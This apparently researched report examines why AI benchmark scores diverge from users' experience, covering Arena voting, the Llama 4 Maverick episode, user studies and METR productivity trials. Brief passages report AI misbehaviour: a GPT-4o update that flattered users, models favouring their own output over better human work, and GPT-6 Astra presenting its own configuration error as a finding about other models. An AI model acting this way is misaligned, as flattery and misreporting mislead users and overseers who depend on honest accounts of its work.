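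A cheerful answer can still correct users, so it is not necessarily sycophantic. But voters may also reward agreement. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that people favour answers that share their stance and, when judging answers, notice errors less than advanced models do. A developer who trains a model on such votes risks teaching it to flatter users, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

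These adjustments work only for qualities that someone has thought to measure. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, developed an early method for finding the others. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of answers by two models to the same prompts and proposes differences between them, such as "formal" versus "friendly".
2. Two other language models judge which answer in each pair is higher on each quality. They judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a judgement that changes with the order counts as a tie.
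3. The system drops qualities on which the judges rarely agree or which don't separate the two models.
4. GPT-4o looks for further differences in the pairs that the remaining qualities fail to tell apart.

When Dunlap and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena conversations, they found that Llama-3-70b was funnier and gave more examples than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which commented more on ethics and limitations. From these qualities, they could tell which model wrote an answer 80% of the time, but could predict the user's preference only 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. A model's style can therefore be easy to recognise but only partly explain whether people like the model.

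Dunlap and colleagues also compared the method's findings with those of 200 people who had studied ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. The method found most of the differences that the people had noticed, but missed that ChatGPT makes up facts. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in the model that proposes the differences.

### Selective submission and the operators' rules

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the Arena score of one of them, Maverick. The version tested on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download. Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results and said that Meta should have made clear that the model was "customized" for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the experimental version's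 answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. The downloadable version ranked about 32nd when Arena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

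Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the problem went well beyond one model. They examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release. Developers did not have to publish every variant's score, so they could publish only the best. In their simulation, Singh and colleagues found that choosing the best of ten variants raised a score by about 100 points. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

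Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed.

The two estimates differ mainly in what they assume about the variants. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about six points, so the luckiest of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65, far more than luck can produce with that many votes. Such variants must really differ in how much voters like them, so new votes would not remove the winner's lead. Arena considers this a benefit, since it thinks a benchmark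 should help developers find their best model. But the variant that voters like best could simply be the one with the longest and most cheerful answers.

Singh and colleagues also objected that large developers receive more data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. That objection is fair, but the result still shows that training on Arena's prompts can help a model with similar ones.

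Arena has adopted some of the recommendations. The right-hand column below follows Arena's rules as of late October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers get private results and may withdraw unreleased models |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, subject to capacity |
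| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas; reasons for removal include newer versions and lost access |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
| Disclose which models have left the leaderboard | Public list of models retired from voting |

The rules do address what happened with Maverick. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the scores of models it tested before release as preliminary until those models collect enough new votes. This addresses scores that are high by chance, but developers can still test several styles in private and release the one that voters prefer. Arena also still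 shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests. Scale AI, by contrast, promises not to give outsiders the preference data behind its rankings.

The methods are still changing. The April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt for a public model, but the October version no longer mentions this option. In May, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so it added correction terms for both biases. A leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June, uses votes and other signals, such as file downloads and retries.

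### Panels that resemble the public

None of these corrections changes who votes. Arena's voters choose to visit the site, and 88.6% of Scale AI's users have a college degree. Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, tried to reduce this bias with HUMAINE. For this project, Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from set age, ethnic and political groups, and weighted the results to match census data. Each participant chose a topic, exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models at once, and then compared them on four qualities and overall.

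Petrova and colleagues' statistical model gives each AI model a general strength plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and political group. It estimates them together and shrinks adjustments that the data don't support. This technique, called partial pooling, guards against mistaking a few chance votes for a distinctive taste, which can happen with the personal rankings.

Of the characteristics studied, age mattered most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of these differences in rank may reflect only small differences in strength, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, also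 came first among older users in both countries.

HUMAINE has its own biases. People who sign up for paid studies may differ from others of the same age and background, and weighting can't correct for that. They also chat because a study asks them to, for about 15 minutes. Most of the conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% involved technical help, so the ranking is of little use to a programmer.

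Participants in the panel also found it easier to tell models apart on some qualities than on others. They declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, probably in part because ordinary conversations rarely test them. On task performance, ties ranged from 32% among the youngest group to 39% among the oldest, but on communication style they were only 17% to 20%. Only 10% of overall votes were ties, so many participants picked a winner without seeing a difference in how well the models did the task. A language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that 92.6% of the conversations achieved their purpose, and when both models give a good enough answer, much of the remaining difference between them is style.

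## Experiments that bring benchmark tasks closer to real use

Voters on a preference site bring different tasks, word them differently and judge the answers by different standards, so votes can't show which of these makes users disagree with benchmarks. Researchers can find out through experiments in which they take tasks with known answers, change part of the test to look more like ordinary use, and check whether the models still compare in the same way.

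### Rewriting coding problems for a particular user

Itzhak and colleagues followed their survey of vibe-testers with a program that imitates what vibe-testers do. They took 100 problems from each of two coding benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which ask for short Python functions and run tests on the result. The program works in three steps:

1. A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile. The profile lists the kind of prompt the user would write and gives each quality of an answer a weight from 1 to 5.
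2. A language model rewrites each problem in that user's voice. A further check asks whether the goal and the set of correct solutions are still the same.
3. Two competing models answer. If only one answer passes the tests, it wins. Otherwise language models, in some cases including the competitors themselves, act as judges, take the user's point of view and compare the answers on seven qualities, such as clarity and workflow fit. The weighted verdicts decide the winner.

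The judges see each pair twice, with the order swapped. If their two verdicts conflict, the more confident one counts.

The researchers invented four users. The beginner is a statistics student who needs code that is "very clear and well-explained", while the advanced developer wants efficient solutions and little guidance. For comparison, they paraphrased each problem neutrally, for example by adding "Perform the following task:". The table gives the share of MBPP+ comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download.

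| User | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The original prompts are identical for all four users, so the spread in the first column comes from the criteria alone. GPT-5.1 nearly always wins when the answers are judged for an advanced developer and nearly always loses when they are judged for a beginner. Itzhak and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give a brief solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long explanations like a tutor's.

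The personalised prompts state what the user wants, and GPT-5.1 is quite able to explain things when asked. Its poor result with the beginner's criteria reflected its default style rather than a lack of ability. That result applies to a real beginner who pastes in a bare exercise, but one who mentions being new to Python gets something closer to the personalised result.

Correctness played little part in this. Both models passed the tests on about 94% of the original problems. In a separate analysis, Itzhak and colleagues counted every problem that both models solved as a tie, and GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose only from 2% to 10%. So about nine-tenths of the 74-point rise in the table came from problems that both models had solved. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the shifts are "mostly not driven by" such problems, but for this pair of models the opposite is true in their own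 figures. This doesn't undermine the method, because vibe-testers are often choosing between two correct answers.

The size of the effect depends on which models are compared. Against the older GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 went from 9% to 94% for the beginner. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 48% to 93% against the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. But Qwen3-32B stayed at 54% against the smaller Qwen3-14B, perhaps because the two have similar default styles.

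Personalised prompts are also longer, and length alone could have changed the answers. To test this, the researchers added only one to three words, changing "Write a function" to "Write a simple function" for the beginner or "Write an efficient function" for the developer. GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 3% to 16% for the beginner and fell from 91% to 84% for the developer. A single well-chosen word can therefore produce some of the effect of a full rewrite. The full rewrites add background, constraints and a requested style at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

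Invented users may be simpler than real ones. Itzhak and colleagues also built two profiles from public material and tested them on 25 problems. One came from a beginner's posts on a Reddit forum for learning Python, and GPT-5.1's win rate for this profile rose from 4% to 68%, much as it had for the invented beginner. The other came from *Fireship*, a YouTube channel for advanced programmers. For this profile, GPT-5.1 won only 28% of the time on the original prompts, compared with 91% for the invented developer, probably because the channel needs simple explanations for its audience. A user's level of expertise therefore isn't enough to predict which answer they will prefer.

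### Can models judge on a user's behalf?

Qwen3-14B and the two contestants themselves judged the contest between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. When Itzhak and colleagues counted only Qwen3-14B's votes, the beginner's result held up, with a rise from 7% to 72%. But GPT-5.1's win rate on personalised prompts dropped from 58% to 40% for the advanced developer, who now preferred GPT-OSS-20B, and from 43% to 20% for the AI researcher.

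GPT-5.1 may have had another advantage, because it also wrote the personalised prompts. When Qwen3-32B wrote them instead, GPT-5.1 won 40% of the beginner's comparisons, which is no longer a majority but still far above the 4% it won on the original prompts. Itzhak and colleagues think its share probably fell because GPT-5.1 was not among the judges in this run.

The change of judges can't explain the whole drop. The 77% in the main experiment is an average over three judges. Qwen3-14B's figure was 72% and GPT-5.1's was at most 100%, so GPT-OSS-20B's must have been at least 59% if each judge cast the same number of votes. On that assumption, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B averaged at least 65% on the prompts that GPT-5.1 wrote, compared with 40% on the prompts that Qwen3-32B wrote. The difference in prompts must therefore explain about 25 points or more of the drop. GPT-5.1 may write requests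 that suit its own way of answering, or Qwen3-32B may be worse at conveying what a beginner wants.

Six graduate students checked the model judges' verdicts. Each saw 12 pairs of answers, without knowing which models had written them, and chose the answer in each pair that better suited a given persona. On the original prompts, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the model judges 89% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had excluded pairs on which the model judges disagreed too much.

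On the personalised prompts, the students agreed with one another only 40% of the time and with the models 50% of the time. People choosing at random among the three possible answers (A, B or a tie) would agree about a third of the time. The models agreed with one another on all of these pairs. The students said the task was exhausting and that they sometimes skimmed the longer answers. Only eight of the 32 pairs used personalised prompts, and Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the check inconclusive.

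The evidence is strongest for the first column of the table, where people and models mostly agree that a beginner and a developer would choose differently. The rise to 77% is based on language models' judgements. The students were also an imperfect check, because they had to imagine being a beginner. Actual beginners, judging answers to their own exercises, would know what they wanted without reading a profile.

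### Giving test questions to real people

Unlike the previous experiment, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people prompt the model to answer test questions. It used 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU on mathematics at three levels, conceptual physics and moral reasoning, chosen after questions with errors were removed.

Participants answered three questions alone and then nine more with the help of an unnamed chatbot, which was randomly chosen to be either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked. Some were randomly assigned to try each of the nine questions alone before turning to the chatbot, and others went straight to it. Participants earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilot studies, but the main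 analysis uses only data from the 650 people recruited for the final, preregistered study.

Chang and colleagues also tested each model alone, 50 times per question, and found that the result depended heavily on how they asked. When the model had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, its scores differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by 21 percentage points on average. When the researchers let the model answer freely and then extracted its choice, the difference was 10 points, so changing the answer format alone removed about half of the gap. Chatbots do better on sums when they can write out their working, as they can in ordinary use.

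Even when the models answered in free text, the test exaggerated the difference between them. GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points on average when the models answered alone, by 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 points when people tried the question themselves first.

Chang and colleagues give two reasons. First, on a benchmark the model gets the whole question with all its answer options, while people paraphrase, leave things out and expect the model to fill the gaps. As a result, the model gets some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Second, people notice some of the model's mistakes, and a weaker model makes more mistakes for them to notice.

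A little algebra shows how both effects narrow the gap. Suppose a model working alone is right on a share $a$ of the questions. With a user, a share $l$ of those right answers is lost, and the user ends up with the right answer on a share $r$ of the questions the model would have got wrong. The user's accuracy is then

$$u = a(1 - l) + (1 - a)r$$

If $l$ and $r$ are the same for both models, the difference between their users is

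$$u_1 - u_2 = (a_1 - a_2)(1 - l - r)$$

For a 25-point difference to shrink to 9 points, $l + r$ must be 0.64, and for it to shrink to 5 points, 0.8. Lost and rescued answers narrow the gap equally, but they have opposite effects on users' scores. If a model is right 85% of the time and its users lose 64% of its right answers and rescue none of the wrong ones, they score 31%. If they lose none and rescue 64%, they score 95%. Whether a narrower gap between models is good or bad therefore depends on which effect caused it.

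The separate results suggest that both effects occurred. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did much better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o by itself, so on balance they lost right answers. People using Llama-3.1-8b did about as well as the model alone, as would happen if they caught enough of its errors to make up for the right answers they lost. The gap was also smaller among people who had tried the question first, at 5 points rather than 9. This would make sense if having their own answer helped them catch a wrong one, though the difference is not large.

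Individual questions were even harder to predict than averages. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy when working alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been 0.88 or higher if the two had differed only by chance. Adding people's accuracy without help to the prediction raised the correlation to only 0.55 for those who tried the question first and 0.63 for those who didn't.

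GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b both date from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. Users now have few errors to correct, so their main effect is to lower accuracy by writing incomplete prompts. A newer model may reduce that loss too by asking for the missing information. The 9- and 5-point figures are therefore a poor guide to any pair of models that people choose between today. The same causes should still apply to harder work, where models do make mistakes and users have more to explain.

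The participants were also answering someone else's questions, with the full text in front of them. People with their own problem often have no such text and may not know which details matter, but they know their situation better than a paid participant knows an exam question. The losses in daily use could therefore be larger or smaller.

### Medical decisions by the public

People often can't tell which details of a health problem matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public written descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the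 control group used whatever source they normally would.

Bean and colleagues also gave the descriptions directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

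The loss was much greater for naming conditions (the users' rate was at least 64% lower than the models') than for choosing an action (at least 21% lower). This may be partly because a person can pick the right action from a short list by luck or caution, but can't easily guess the name of a disease. In some conversations, people left out symptoms that the model needed. In others, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the person didn't include it in their answer.

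Benchmarks don't measure this second problem because they score the model's answer without testing how a reader interprets it. A model can pass a medical test by listing the right condition among several, but a reader may pick the wrong one.

The comparison with the control group matters most to someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot, because a chatbot that loses half its accuracy in conversation could still be worth using if a web search did worse. In this study, web search did no worse than the chatbots. However, the participants were acting out an illness from a written description, while a real patient can check whether a pain gets worse on moving and has a stronger reason to read the answer closely. The models were also from 2024, so the figures are not a fair estimate of what current chatbots would achieve.

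Studies with real people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the user. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on part of their data, which raised the correlation between its results and those of real users by 22 to 26 points on questions it had not seen. In Bean and colleagues' study, conversations with simulated patients did not predict the human participants' failures. Training may explain the difference, since Chang and colleagues' simulator had learned from thousands of real conversations about the same kind of question. A simulator that no one has checked against real users may describe symptoms better than real patients do.

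### Testing models on an organisation's own work

Most office work has no answer key, unlike exam questions and written scenarios. Early in 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* counts a task as complete only if Ho would want to use the result. The AI failed all of his tasks. One was to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack and Epoch's own website. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, transferred part of the article to Substack but had trouble with the footnotes.

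Epoch has since turned this into a regular test. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

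Staff then checked the work against the rubric described earlier. A score of 100% means that Epoch could leave the task to the model. The rubric is more lenient than Ho's rule, which gives no credit for nearly usable work, even work that could score 65% on the rubric.

The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to design a workable experiment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models. Most of such a report might be sound, but a reader who trusted it would reach a false conclusion. When Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, it included too much information.

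In that round the two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65%, although Astra was by then three points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on the index, with Fable 5.2 scoring a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's own tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

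Whether a gap of 17 points could be due to chance depends on how much the difference between the two models varies from task to task. Suppose that difference has a standard deviation of 25 points, which is only a guess. With 11 tasks, as in October, the standard error of the average difference would be $25/\sqrt{11} \approx 7.5$ points. A gap of 17 points would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but one of 10 points easily could. Having only one attempt per task adds to the uncertainty.

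Hong found that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. No model fully succeeded partly because Epoch drops tasks from the test once models can do them. For example, once Fable 5.1 could make acceptable basic charts most of the time, Epoch removed that task and began to automate it. The test is therefore good for comparing models on unsolved work, but it understates how much of Epoch's work they can already take over.

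In the November round, the models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people. A model with this bias can't reliably check its own report before submitting it, and its judgement is doubtful in any contest it takes part in.

GDPx, SemiAnalysis's benchmark of professional tasks, puts the same two models in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra first and Fable 5.2 second, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Kan and colleagues built the tasks with 14 specialist partners and chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, quantitative trading and materials science. They describe the overall winner as bad at software engineering. GDPx leaves out graphic design and short research reports, which carry a lot of weight in Epoch's results. Both rankings can be right, and a company whose work resembles neither set of tasks would learn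 more from testing the models on ten of its own.

### Prompt, criteria, user or task

The four experiments locate the gap between benchmarks and experience in different places, because each changes a different part of the test.

| Experiment | What changes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and colleagues, original prompts | The criteria for judging answers | Real users |
| Itzhak and colleagues, personalised prompts | The wording and detail of the request | Real users, and a successful human check |
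| Chang and colleagues | Who talks to the model | Users' own questions |
| Bean and colleagues | Who describes the problem and interprets the advice | Real illness |
| Hong | The task and the standard for accepting it | Help and correction from a user |

The numbers from these experiments can't be ranked to find the biggest cause. A win rate counts how often one answer is better, however slightly, so a small but consistent difference in style can move it from 3% to 77%. A few points of accuracy on a medical question may matter far more to the person asking. The remedy also depends on the cause. If the problem is the prompt, users can fix some of it themselves by saying who they are and what they need. If it is the criteria or the task, they need a test that resembles their own work. If people misread good advice, a more accurate model won't help much unless its explanations are also clearer.

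## Experiments that compare felt benefit with measured benefit

To find out whether users are right about how much a model helps them, researchers have to measure the help and ask users about it in the same study. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran the best-known study of this kind between February and June 2025. Its researchers timed 16 programmers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

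Developers in the study expected AI to cut their completion times by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate than the developers', with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting a cut of 38%.

Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The coding agents of late 2026 are far more capable, so the slowdown result is out of date. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant than the slowdown, because people still estimate their own time savings in the same way.

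### How the trial worked

Each developer listed real bug fixes, features and other work, and split any task longer than about two hours into smaller ones. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 tasks, and had to work without AI on the other 110.

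The study defined the tasks before random assignment and measured how long each one took, including changes made after another developer's review. This avoids a problem with studies that count lines of code or completed changes, because AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting the same work into more pieces.

Some tasks are much bigger than others, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for the forecasts. In simplified form, their model is

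$$\ln T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \gamma \ln F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $A_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $F_i$ is the forecast time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. The effect of AI is $e^{\beta} - 1$, which came to 0.19. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder.

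Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers overused AI because they were too optimistic about it, and they already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, much of the AI's output was unreliable, and the models lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The evidence for any single cause is tentative because it comes from small subgroups and interviews.

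### Why the developers misjudged the effect

A developer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took but has to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI. If the developer remembers the 119 minutes correctly and believes that AI cut the time by 20%, they must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand ($119/0.8$), almost 50% more than it actually would have.

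The developers did nearly half their tasks without AI, so they could compare their speed with and without it. But each completed only about 15 tasks, and METR's confidence interval implies that even tasks with the same forecast varied widely in completion time, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log time. A comparison based on one developer's 15 tasks would have a standard error of roughly 30%, too large to reveal a 19% slowdown.

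The developers' average estimate was wrong by nearly 40 percentage points in AI's favour. Something other than noise of this kind must have pushed the estimates up, because noise should have made some developers too pessimistic and others too optimistic, leaving the average about right.

One likely cause is that people mistake less effort for less time. Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output or doing nothing visible. Some said that work with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests it offered them something other than speed.

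In experiments with short tasks, people also overestimated how fast they would be with AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), they predicted that tasks would take 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. On the easy versions, people needed 70 seconds with AI and 60 without, because typing a request and reading the reply took longer than doing the task. They did find the work easier with AI. People who had already done a task with AI were less likely to agree that working alone was faster, so experience did not correct the mistake.

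*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests that an effortless task doesn't feel long, even when it is, and that the same task feels long without AI help. This would explain why the METR developers overestimated how long their work would have taken without AI. It remains a hypothesis because neither study varied effort while holding time constant.

### The 2026 update and the developers who refused

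METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its February update (METR, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

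Both new intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers' interval also includes a time saving of more than a third. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup.

Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, which caused problems for the trial. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

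A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand and 4% less time with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds a 4% saving, although AI would cut the total time for all ten by 65%.

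Other problems probably push the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short. Developers who ran AI agents in the background while doing something else found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people who would otherwise have tolerated working without AI.

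METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the benefit. This assumes developers were at least roughly right about which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, since developers were wrong about whether AI helped at all. But a tenfold difference is much easier to notice than a 20% one, and developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot.

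The refusals are good evidence that these developers found AI helpful, because they gave up $50 an hour to avoid working by hand, whereas ticking "very helpful" on a survey costs nothing. But the refusals don't show whether the developers valued speed or comfort. One compared coding by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and people can pay for a ride because it is comfortable as well as because it is quick. Continued use doesn't prove that a tool saves time either, since some developers kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down on average.

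Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what that value would have been without AI.

AI can increase speed more than value because it changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of ten, but if the project hardly needed a dashboard, the tenfold speed-up adds little value. This is one reason the reported threefold speed-up is so much larger than anything in METR's trials, which timed only work that the developers had already planned.

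METR suspects that some respondents also exaggerate. It examined seven people whose answers to at least two of the value questions implied a gain of tenfold or more. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they corrected their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, but their work may instead suit AI less well.

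The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for one month. METR treats this as weak evidence because nobody had to pay and a language model estimated the salaries. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

### Ratings that follow expectations

Developers in the METR study expected AI to reduce their task time by 24% and later estimated that it had done so by 20%, so their expectations may have shaped their memories. Other researchers have tested whether expectations can change ratings when no AI is involved.

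In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles online. The researchers falsely told some of them that an AI was watching them through their webcam and adjusting the difficulty. These people expected to do better and rated their performance more highly, but the description had no significant effect on how many errors they made.

A fake AI may sometimes improve performance as well. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that participants responded faster and did better with a fake system, even when researchers told them to expect poor results from it. If so, measured benefit can include a placebo effect unless the comparison group also believes it has help. Such an effect would have favoured AI in METR's first trial, so it can't explain the slowdown.

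The effect doesn't always appear. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people clicked back and forth between two targets with a mouse that supposedly had AI support. The claim of AI support raised their expectations, but not their performance or their later ratings. In interviews, they still credited the supposed AI with making their movements smoother. People can see at once whether a click hits its target, so expectations may influence their judgement less than they would with a puzzle whose difficulty they can't judge.

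In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 participants each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. They first read a page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. They then used the model to create an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

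Before starting the three tasks, people who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read an overly modest one rated it at 4.79, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations ($d = 0.66$). After the tasks, the difference was smaller but still present.

The remaining gap is more striking than it looks because the people given inflated descriptions gave higher ratings, on average, to worse models. A model's description could be inflated only if the family included a stronger model, so two-thirds of these people were using the weakest model in the family, while two-thirds of those given modest descriptions were using the strongest. The gap may have narrowed partly because people noticed how good their model was.

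The quality of the finished work depended on the model, not on the description. How much people changed their opinion of the model was strongly related to whether it had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two rating scales), but unrelated to the quality of their work (−0.01 and 0.11).

Morabito and colleagues conclude that users rate "the pitch, not the product". The effect of the description is well supported, because the researchers assigned it at random. The claim that quality doesn't matter has weaker support. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. With such noisy scores, the study could easily have missed a modest link between quality and opinion. A strong relationship between exceeded expectations and improved opinions is not surprising, because saying that a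 model exceeded one's expectations is nearly the same as saying that one now thinks more highly of it.

Arena's blind voting protects fairly well against this effect, but surveys and reviews are exposed to it because people usually know which model they are using and have often read about it first.

### Ratings of flattering answers

People favour answers that agree with them even when the model's name is hidden. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

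Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

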